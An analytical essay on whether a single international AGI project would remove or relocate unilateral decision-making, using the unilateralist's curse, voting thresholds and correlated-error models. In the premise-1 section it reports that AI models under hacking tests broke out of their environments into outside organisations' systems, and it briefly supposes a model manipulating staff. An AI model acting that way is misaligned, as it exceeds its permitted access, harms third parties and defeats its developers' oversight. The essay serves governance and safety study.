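# Whether a single AGI project removes unilateral action or moves it inside the project

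## The proposal for a single AGI project

A single AGI project is a proposed organisation that several states would govern together and that alone could develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. No such organisation exists. Published designs date back to at least 2023, and most would merge competing companies, and sometimes competing national efforts, into one body. Supporters hope this would slow a dangerous race, make the technology harder to steal, and stop any one developer from taking a catastrophic step by itself.

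Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis cite a looser one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which covers systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets a stricter one, under which the system must do essentially all useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A government could therefore think AGI had arrived under the looser definition but was still years away under the stricter one.

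### Models, weights and chips

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and later on practice tasks, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the results. Deployment means using the trained model, either to serve customers or internally. A developer can also release the weights for anyone to download, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

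Training the largest models takes months and many specialised chips. Researchers measure the computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (written in 2024 and posted in 2025), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 needed a few years earlier. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would use tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A project on that scale is hard to hide, so most of the proposals would be enforced through chips.

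Copying a finished model is easy by comparison. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that weights are "just a list of numbers". A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Running the model is harder. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them just to hold the weights, and far more to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents at once. Someone who steals the file has everything the training run produced, but cannot use it at scale without a data centre. A leak is still dangerous even if the leaker owns no hardware, because a small company could rent 25 chips. A state with one of the project's data centres on its soil already has the chips and lacks only the file, or perhaps only the password.

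### Development in late 2026

As of December 2026, several US companies lead the field, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offering the strongest public models. Chinese laboratories are some months behind and release the weights of many of their models. Each company decides for itself what to train and when to deploy it, within the law of the countries where it operates. Other countries have few of the resources needed to build such models. Chips, talent and data are mostly in the United States and China, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey pointed out in *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States.

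The post also gives an example of who controls access to AI models. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after its stated reason proved to be exaggerated. Within a month, a company and then a government had each decided whether Europe could use the model, without needing Europe's agreement. Governments as well as companies already have power over a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability).

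The nearest thing to an international project is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027. This is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield expected a frontier cluster to cost by about 2030. The initiative aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers,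 but it adds another developer without requiring any existing one to stop.

### What each proposal would consolidate

Many of these ideas are called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone, but the name covers different plans. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, uses it to mean an international megaproject that centralises the training of frontier models in one facility. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues for a CERN for AI largely on the ground that European hospitals and manufacturers need home-grown systems they can trust, which does not require a world monopoly.

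Some people in the industry are sympathetic to the idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other major company were willing. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

Brundage describes one of the more detailed proposals. A growing coalition of companies and countries would merge its work into one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The project would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then push AI well past human ability and distribute smaller versions of the resulting AI around the world. He gives two practical reasons for merging. Expertise is scattered, so the best security engineer in the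 field currently protects only one company's models, which may not be the most capable ones. And a project with a very large lead could slow down, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. The second reason depends on the size of the lead, and Brundage worries that "rogue projects" outside the coalition might close the gap by learning its methods.

The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) goes furthest. Hausenloy and colleagues would make it the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would outlaw all other training runs above a fixed amount of computation. They suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, by Belfield's figure. Cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, would block anything larger. Hausenloy and colleagues chose to restrict computation because chips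 are physical and easy to detect, and every AI system needs them, whatever its design. They concede that better algorithms would achieve the same capability with less computation, so the limit would have to fall over time. They leave aside whether states would accept such a moratorium. *Taking control* (2023) puts the same consortium under a global cap on computation and describes it as the world's only AGI project.

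The proposal would house the consortium in one isolated, heavily guarded facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. It also leaves open the option of a network of up to about ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would still formally be a single project.

MacAskill's plan is less drastic and gives the United States the leading role. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States and a group of allies would found the project, hire one or more existing companies to do the technical work, and forbid frontier training outside it unless the project approved. His draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, while data centres and encrypted pieces of the weights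 would be spread among the founding members. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says openly that other countries would get real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and only tentatively thinks such a project desirable. He is clearer that the gains would come from combining a monopoly on AGI development with some check on the leading country becoming a dictatorship.

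Belfield also puts the United States in charge of a partnership with allied democracies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. China would stay outside. He would allow private training runs but give the partnership the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively for a time, so that private and national efforts gradually joined it. The field would shrink "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Citizens of participating states could use the resulting model through a connection to the central project, or the project could give the weights to a licensed company or agency in each state. The choice matters because the second option would put a copy of the model in every country that chose it.

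Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a similar-looking project that would not consolidate the field. Mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, would pool chips, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models. New techniques for splitting one training run across distant data centres make this more practical, although nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of them at the scale of the largest models. The partnership would exist alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories, so it would add one more developer able to make a dangerous mistake. Its members would gain a say in how a frontier model is trained and tested. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think a group of democracies might choose to stay out of the commercial race, though they do not claim that it would be cautious by default.

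### The argument under test

The case for consolidation as a cure for unilateral action comes down to three lines:

1. Many developers can each take a catastrophic step alone.
2. One project is one decision-maker.
3. So consolidation removes unilateral action.

Premise 1 covers steps such as training a system that its makers cannot control, deploying it too early, and releasing weights that help someone build a weapon. Some evidence for it came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also got into outside organisations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that OpenAI was testing with safeguards down and that Anthropic had misconfigured its environments. The intrusions were mistakes rather than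 deliberate attacks. They support the word "alone" in premise 1 better than the word "catastrophic", because no other developer or government had a chance to object before the tests reached other people's computers, but the damage was limited. With more capable models, the same freedom could lead to much greater harm, so premise 1 seems reasonable enough to grant.

The problem is premise 2, which is nearly true by definition as a statement about organisation charts but too weak to support the conclusion. The conclusion requires that nobody inside the project, and none of the governments behind it, can bring about a dangerous act before the others can stop it. Merging the companies does not by itself ensure this.

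Belfield argues that an allied partnership "reduces the chance of a single unilateral decision-maker taking a very risky decision", because the participants would have to share and discuss evidence and an unhappy ally could leave. Yet he also expects the US Government to be the primary decision-maker, with the others notified or consulted. Consultation may well improve a decision. But leaving after a reckless deployment does not prevent it, and a threat to leave works only if the government announces its plans and cares whether the ally stays.

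Other designers take precautions that would make little sense if premise 2 were simply true. Brundage lists someone "taking over" the project among the worst outcomes, and he wants security tight enough that removing the weights would require a visible series of decisions involving many people. Forethought's plan gives the leaders of every founding member a switch to shut down the data centres, in case the United States tries to seize them once AGI exists.

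The inference to line 3 has a further problem. Even if the project acted as one decision-maker, that decision-maker could still take the catastrophic step, and no outside rival would be left to respond. Consolidation would have some value because it would cut the number of parties able to act alone from many to one, but it would not remove unilateral action. If premise 2 is false, the number inside the project could be well above one. The obvious candidates are the director, factions within the organisation, member states that hold copies of the model, staff who could leak the weights, and political leaders who could overrule the project's safety authority (the body with formal power to forbid or halt training and deployment).

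## What counts as a unilateral decision point

Counting the parties that could act alone inside a single project requires a rule for who belongs in the count. A starting point is the definition in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which calls a situation unilateralist when each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, whether the others cooperate or resist. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

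A unilateral decision point is a person, body or state in that position with respect to some consequential act. It has to pass three tests:

1. Means: it has the equipment, access and knowledge that the act requires.
2. Independence: it needs nobody else's cooperation.
3. Speed: it can finish before others can stop it.

Whether someone is a unilateral decision point can differ from one act to the next, and it can depend on small technical details. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a two-terabyte model out of a data centre, and the security staff need an hour to notice and cut the connection. At ten gigabits per second the copy takes about 27 minutes, so the engineer is a decision point. At one gigabit per second it takes almost four and a half hours, so the staff can stop it and the engineer is no longer a decision point, despite having the same rank, password and contract.

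Logicians have a more exact version of the independence test. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, works in coalition logic, the study of what groups can bring about. A group C can enforce a set of outcomes X if

∃ s_C ∀ s_R : o(s_C, s_R) ∈ X

Here s_C is what the group does, s_R is what everyone else does, and o is the resulting outcome. The formula means that the group has some course of action that leads to X whatever the others do. A unilateral decision point is the case where the group has only one member. Reaching X by luck doesn't count. For example, if two players each lay down a coin, neither alone can guarantee that the coins match, though together they can. This logic treats everyone as choosing at once, but people in a real organisation act in sequence. Speed therefore needs its own test, and "whatever the others do" has to mean whatever they could still do in time.

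### Authority and ability

None of the tests includes permission as a criterion. A party can have the legal authority to decide on an action without the practical ability to carry it out, and vice versa.

A rule requiring review takes away people's authority to act alone but not their ability to do so, as two low-stakes incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began giving answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI traced this to an unauthorised change, made at about 3:15 in the morning, to Grok's prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before it answers). Somebody had got around xAI's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A few months earlier, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing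 Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought this would help and hadn't asked anyone, Fortune (2025) reported. The company reversed both changes.

In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Ilya Sutskever, one of the board members who had removed him, later testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026). The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it needed the staff's cooperation to keep him out.

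*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a general economic model of how the right to make a decision can be separated from actual control over it. In the model, a superior can overrule a subordinate but benefits from doing so only after coming to understand the options. If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's own proposal is approved on trust with probability (1 − E)e. So a board that understands 40% of a well-informed director's proposals approves the other 60% on trust. Overload and urgency increase that share, and an AGI project would probably have a lot of both.

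The result depends on the superior preferring a proposal she doesn't understand to no proposal. Some designers would reverse that default. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes rules for a project run by the US government alone. Its technical teams would have to persuade a supermajority of an expert board that a model was safe before advancing it to the next stage, such as use inside the project. A board that followed this rule would block any model it didn't understand.

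For catastrophic acts, the count should include every party able to act alone, with or without authority, because a model deployed without permission is as dangerous as one deployed with it. Authority still affects the count indirectly by changing whose help a party can get, since most people follow orders they think are lawful and balk at others.

### Proceeding, halting and undoing

The power to proceed is the ability to make a risky act happen, and the power to halt is the ability to stop or block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two as mirror images. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support, so good resolutions may fail too often, just as bad initiatives go ahead too often when anyone can launch them. (How often is a matter of probability, which the next section works out.)

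A party that lacks one of these powers may still have the other. Wang distinguishes parties that can force an outcome, force its opposite, force either, or force neither. An ordinary voter is in the last group, able neither to pass a bill nor to veto it. In Forethought's plan, decrypting the weights would take the key shares of two-thirds of the nine founding states, or six. One state can't decrypt the weights alone, and it can't block decryption because the other eight can proceed without it. Four states together could block decryption, and six could either decrypt or block. A state with one share is therefore not a decision point in either direction, at least while nobody has a decrypted copy. If decryption required all nine shares, any one founder could block it.

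Whether a decision is unilateral depends on the size of the smallest group that can enforce it, since any larger group containing that one can enforce it too. Six founders who decrypted the weights over the objections of the other three would not be acting unilaterally in this sense. A vote can be unilateral if one member holds enough votes to decide it. Forethought's plan leaves most decisions to a simple majority and gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the United States could make those decisions alone, but deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The members of a group also have to be independent of one another, because a state that could force five others to hand over their key shares would in effect hold six.

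Wang also restates the result that if one party can enforce an outcome, everyone else combined cannot enforce the opposite, since otherwise the same thing would both happen and not happen. So if a charter lets the director launch a model and lets the board stop the launch, they can't both have the last word in practice, and whoever acts faster will often have it.

Whether anyone can undo the act also matters. Bostrom and colleagues think the problem is worse for irreversible acts but also exists for reversible ones, because undoing a mistake takes effort and the harm may come before anybody notices. xAI could restore Grok's old prompt but couldn't retract the answers it had already given. After a leak or release of the weights, a developer can't even restore the earlier state. A halt is usually easier to reverse, as developers can restart a training run from its last saved state. Hastings-Woodhouse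 accordingly suggests simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for irreversible ones, and would also require a supermajority to resume training after a pause.

### A director, an engineer and a president

A director might need a board vote to deploy a model but also have an administrator account that lets them deploy it alone. If the board would find out only afterwards, the director is a unilateral decision point, whatever the charter requires. This would change if the software required a second person's approval, unless the director could use the account to create another user and approve the deployment as that user. A slow release might also change it, if the board's own staff were watching and could stop it partway.

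The engineer who can pause a training run is harder to classify. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a run on suspicion of extreme and imminent danger, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people and finally the board. An hour matters little in a run that lasts for months, but it could be decisive if an AI system were improving itself within hours or minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. A saboteur could also use this power to raise false alarms, which is one reason longer pauses would need senior approval.

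However, the engineer would have to ask a designated senior colleague, the only intermediary, to stop the run. Strictly, then, the engineer fails the independence test, and the colleague gains an unintended power. By ignoring the request, the colleague could keep a dangerous run going, at least until someone else stepped in. Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate the job and keep whoever held it away from the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. These sensible precautions protect better against the model deceiving the colleague than against the colleague stubbornly ignoring a request.

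The president of the United States would depend on the same person. In this design the president may order a halt without consulting anyone, but the data centres have no outside connection for switching them off remotely, so somebody inside has to carry out the order. This formal need for cooperation makes little difference if everyone in the chain would obey at once, and a president who could replace an unwilling subordinate within an hour would be delayed by only an hour. OpenAI's board also gave an order, but the staff wouldn't go along with it. An organisation chart therefore can't show whether a leader counts as a unilateral decision point. That depends on a prediction about whether other people would comply and, if not, whether the leader could find someone who would in time.

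### What consolidation can do to a decision point

When several developers become one project, each existing decision point can disappear or pass to somebody else, and new ones can appear.

Releasing weights is an example of elimination. Today a company that has trained a frontier model can decide alone to publish its weights. Under Forethought's plan, publication would require the double two-thirds agreement, and no single founder could defy the vote because the key would be split among the founders. If the encryption worked and no complete copy existed elsewhere, nobody could publish the weights alone, as several companies can now. A treaty that only banned publication would remove a company's authority to publish but not its ability to do so.

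The decision to start a very large training run would move inside the project. The heads of a few companies make that decision now. Forethought's plan doesn't list it among the major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold. The members would first agree by supermajority on a policy for scaling up safely, and that might constrain the choice. Still, one decision point would remain where there had been several, and the runs would be larger, since MacAskill wants the project to fund runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

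Belfield's option of placing a copy of the weights in each participating state would create new decision points. With enough chips, a state that had never come close to training a frontier model could run this one for purposes its partners opposed, retrain it to remove the safeguards, or publish it. Consolidation can also create powers to halt, sometimes on purpose. If each founder's leader could use the data-centre kill switches in Forethought's plan alone, the plan would add nine such powers.

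All of these changes could happen in the same merger, so the number of companies that disappear is a poor guide to the number of decision points that do. "One organisation" is a legal description of who signs the contracts, owns the chips and answers in court. Aghion and Tirole argue that formally integrated organisations can differ greatly in how integrated they are in practice, and the examples here support this. One employee at xAI, a single company, rewrote Grok's instructions without asking. If nine governments split a key, none of them could decrypt the weights alone, even though they would remain separate sovereign states. A merger reduces the number of parties able to act alone only if it also changes who holds the passwords and keys, whose approval the software requires, and who controls the buildings.

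## The unilateralist's curse and the cost of letting anyone refuse

Every additional party that can act alone makes a harmful act more likely, even if all of them are careful and want what is best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and make an enormously powerful bomb possible. He told nobody at first, and other physicists who noticed the same thing may have kept quiet too. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. His disclosure was enough to set off Britain's bomb project, however many others had stayed silent. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

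In the model, n agents can each carry out some act alone. The act has a true value V, which is positive if it helps the world and negative if it harms it, and V is the same whoever acts. No agent knows V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the agents have no general bias towards acting.

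Suppose the act is harmful. An agent will carry it out by mistake only if the error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance of this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and each agent holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all n agents hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth, then p is about 0.16. A single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time, while the chance that at least one agent makes it is 58% with five agents and 97% with twenty. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that this chance approaches 100% as n grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the act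 is so harmful that even the largest error could not make it look good.

The curse also weakens as the harm grows. With five agents, the 58% falls to 11% if V is −2 and to less than 1% if V is −3. Well-meaning people are therefore unlikely to do something obviously terrible, and the curse is worst for acts whose harm is about as large as the uncertainty over it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think developing AI far beyond human ability may be such a case. Even developers who try to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome.

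When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value as the group grows. The most optimistic of five agents in the example overestimates V by about 1.2 on average. Groups can still judge well when they combine their members' judgments. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result, implies that if people are right more often than not and err independently, a large group's majority will almost always be right. The average of many estimates also tends to be close to the truth.

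### Unanimity and the rules in between

A group can avoid this by requiring everyone to agree, but then any one member can block a good act. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. In the model, suppose an act has V = +1 and needs the consent of all five agents. Each agent wrongly refuses 16% of the time, so the group blocks the act 58% of the time.

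A threshold rule, under which an act needs k approvals out of n, lies between these extremes. If each member approves with probability a, independently of the others, then

P(at least k approve) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For the five agents above, a is 0.16 for the harmful act and 0.84 for the good one.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful act goes ahead (V = −1) | Good act fails to go ahead (V = +1) |
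|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A simple majority does much better than one person deciding alone, who would make either mistake 16% of the time. Each further approval makes harmful acts rarer and loses more good ones. Whether that is worth it depends on the stakes, and the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show how to choose the best threshold. They use the ratio

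β = (share of bad proposals × loss from each) / (share of good proposals × gain from each)

If β is 1 and members are equally prone to both mistakes, a simple majority is best. Under their formula, the best rule for the five agents here is four approvals once β passes about 5, and unanimity only once it passes about 149. If half of all proposals are bad, unanimity is best only when a bad one does roughly 150 times as much harm as a good one does good. Someone who thinks a mistaken launch could end civilisation will easily accept that ratio. It is much harder to defend for a routine release, or for something like a security fix, where delay is itself dangerous.

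Larger groups can require a smaller fraction of their members to approve. With members this accurate, any β between about 5 and 149 calls for at least three more approvals than refusals, which means four out of five, six out of nine or nine out of fifteen. Six out of nine is also the share of founding states that would have to agree to a deployment under Forethought's plan. If the founders were as accurate as the agents in the example, this threshold would let a harmful act through 0.1% of the time and block a good one 4% of the time. Requiring all nine to agree would block the good one 79% of the time.

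The number of approvals needed in practice may differ from the number in the charter. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz compare organisations in which any unit can approve a proposal with hierarchies in which every level must approve it. The hierarchies reject more good proposals and accept fewer bad ones. Five managers who must each sign off in turn therefore make the same mistakes as a committee of five in which everyone has a veto, even if nobody intended to create five vetoes.

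Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. Suppose a director considers the same harmful launch five times, each time with an independent error, and one yes is enough. The chance of a launch is again 58%, even though the project has only one decision-maker. If five people voted by majority instead, the chance that at least one of five votes would approve the launch would be only 15%. New evidence is a good reason to reconsider a launch, but a project that can't reverse launches should be careful about how often it reconsiders one.

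### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues think that someone who can act alone for the common good, and knows that others can too, should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They call this the principle of conformity, and it also applies to blocking an act. They suggest three ways of following it.

One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If the five agents averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would carry out the harmful act only 1.3% of the time. This works better than a majority vote because a vote doesn't count how strongly each person leans. But people may still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is the act in dispute. Scientists who want advice on whether to publish a dangerous discovery, for example, can't consult everyone without revealing it.

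People who can't consult one another can still correct for the curse in their own reasoning. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the item more than anyone else, so a sensible bidder estimates its value on the assumption that everyone else bid less. Similarly, an agent should estimate an act's value on the assumption that everyone else decided against it. If the true values of acts also follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above about 1. For four agents, this cuts the chance of the harmful act from 50% to 9%.

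The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this reasoning to argue that the curse applies only to naive agents. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five agents judges it correctly 84% of the time. An agent who favours the act makes a difference only if the other four oppose it, and in that case the odds are about 149 to 1 that the act is harmful. A rational agent therefore holds back, even without hearing from the others. By the same logic, if a five-member board must be unanimous, a member's veto matters only when the other four approve, so the member should usually put aside ordinary doubts. A veto then makes sense only if a mistake would be about 150 times worse than a missed opportunity.

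The argument is correct for ideally rational agents, as Bostrom and colleagues recognised, but people don't seem to reason this way. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses Holt and Sherman's 1994 auction-style experiments. When winning was a sign of having overestimated the item, people bid 3.78 on average, although the rational bid was about 3.00. When winning was a good sign about the item's value, they bid 0.74, although the rational bid was about 1.00. When winning carried no information, they bid 2.03, very close to the rational 2.00. They could evidently do the basic calculation, but they failed to consider what they could infer from winning.

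Even perfect reasoning can't fully replace communication. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which each agent sees a red or green light, and green correctly signals a good act 75% of the time. If five agents always act on green, a harmful act goes ahead 76% of the time. If good and harmful acts are equally common and equally important, the agents' best strategy without communicating is for each to act on green at random, a little over two times in five. A harmful act still goes ahead 43% of the time, and 14% of good acts never happen. A majority vote among the same five agents would reduce both errors to 10%.

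The remaining way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the five agents agreed that only the tallest could act, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 58% to 16%. Voting works better, and so does following an existing institution that prevents people from acting alone. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. National laws work less well for global risks, because the country most favourable to an act is the most likely to allow it.

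A single project could easily require its members to pool evidence and vote, and former competitors would have less reason to hide their results from one another. It could not make a director reason correctly about being the only one in favour, but it could make this matter less by giving the decision to a group. Because a vote binds only those who respect it, Bostrom and colleagues' further recommendation is also relevant: build institutions in which people rarely have the power to act alone. Splitting a key among several members does this without relying on anyone's restraint.

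They are less sure who should vote. A vote limited to those able to act may favour action, because people who thought the act was harmful may never have developed the means to do it. For example, if votes in a project depended on members' chips or expertise, a state that had avoided frontier AI as too dangerous would have little say. But outsiders may lack the secret information they need to vote well.

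Conformity can also strengthen a group that harms outsiders. The 2013 version gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could break up by leaving. The public is better off if the bosses cannot cooperate. Similarly, if a project's members wanted to use AGI against everyone else, an insider who refused to go along would help the rest of the world.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

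All these figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, but colleagues who read the same safety report and trust the same tests will share some of their mistakes. Suppose that half of the variance in each agent's error comes from a source common to all five and half is specific to that agent. For the harmful act with V = −1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Rule for five agents | Independent errors | Half shared | Entirely shared |
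|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Three must approve | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| All must approve | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because when five people think alike, the chance that at least one of them errs is closer to the chance that a single person does. Shared errors also weaken the safeguards, and if all errors are shared, the voting rule makes no difference. So a merger that gave everyone the same outlook would make lone mistakes less likely, even if everyone kept the same access. But it would also make the project's board worse at catching mistakes that its staff shared.

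*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' being right, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A board of nine with a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to 1.8 independent voters, and no board with that correlation, however large, is equivalent to more than two. Its members also agree more often, including when they are all wrong, so the board gives less warning of its mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. When their errors were independent, at least two advisers were on each side in about 95% of cases. This fell to 63% when the underlying errors had a correlation of 0.5.

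AI advisers could make this worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same kind of calculation, averaging the three models' forecasts is about as informative as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters. Newer models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. If a board's members all asked similar AI systems whether a launch was safe, their judgements could be much less independent than they appeared.

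Discussion has a similar drawback. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that members of expert panels often see the same evidence, so their judgments of the facts are not independent. If that evidence is misleading, adding more experts does not help. Pooling works well when members bring separate evidence. If they adopt the director's opinion instead, the chance of error goes back to 16% however many of them vote.

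The table shows only one pattern of shared errors. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that members' accuracy and the correlation between each pair do not determine how often a majority will be right. It also describes Ladha's 1992 work, which showed that a majority can still beat the average voter if correlation is limited, and that groups whose errors tend to offset each other can improve the result. A project would therefore do well to recruit some board members from rival traditions and have them write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's.

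### Whether the curse is a practical problem

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that it matters in most areas of life. For example, he argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs should likewise try ideas that most people think are worthless, since society benefits from the few that succeed. An AGI project could follow the same pattern by letting any researcher start a small experiment and requiring more approvals as the work moved towards deployment.

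But this depends on the later stages working. Armstrong thinks the curse remains serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, because institutions have not had the chance to learn from earlier mistakes. He thinks future AI fits all three descriptions. Rendall and colleagues saw much the same problem ten years later. They wrote that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety but is hard to achieve between sovereign states.

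Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, objects more broadly to the principle of conformity. Many of history's heroes defied the people around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. People already face strong pressure to conform, from the fear of losing friends to the threat of prison, and the principle would add to it. Hornbein allows that some areas need special caution, such as sharing weapons technology, but thinks altruists acting alone are a minor factor there. The cases of Rotblat and the magazine that published the secret of the hydrogen bomb suggest that they are more than a minor factor.

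Another of Hornbein's heroes is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. His case is a stronger argument for letting individuals halt than for letting them proceed.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm overall. One possible explanation is that people remember the successes better. Another is that the curse balanced an excessive respect for authority, in which case removing the curse alone could make things worse. The 2013 version adds that the many gains from science and innovation may have been one large, lucky gamble rather than separate successes. A good record would then be weak evidence about the next risky technology, particularly one whose mistakes nobody could reverse.

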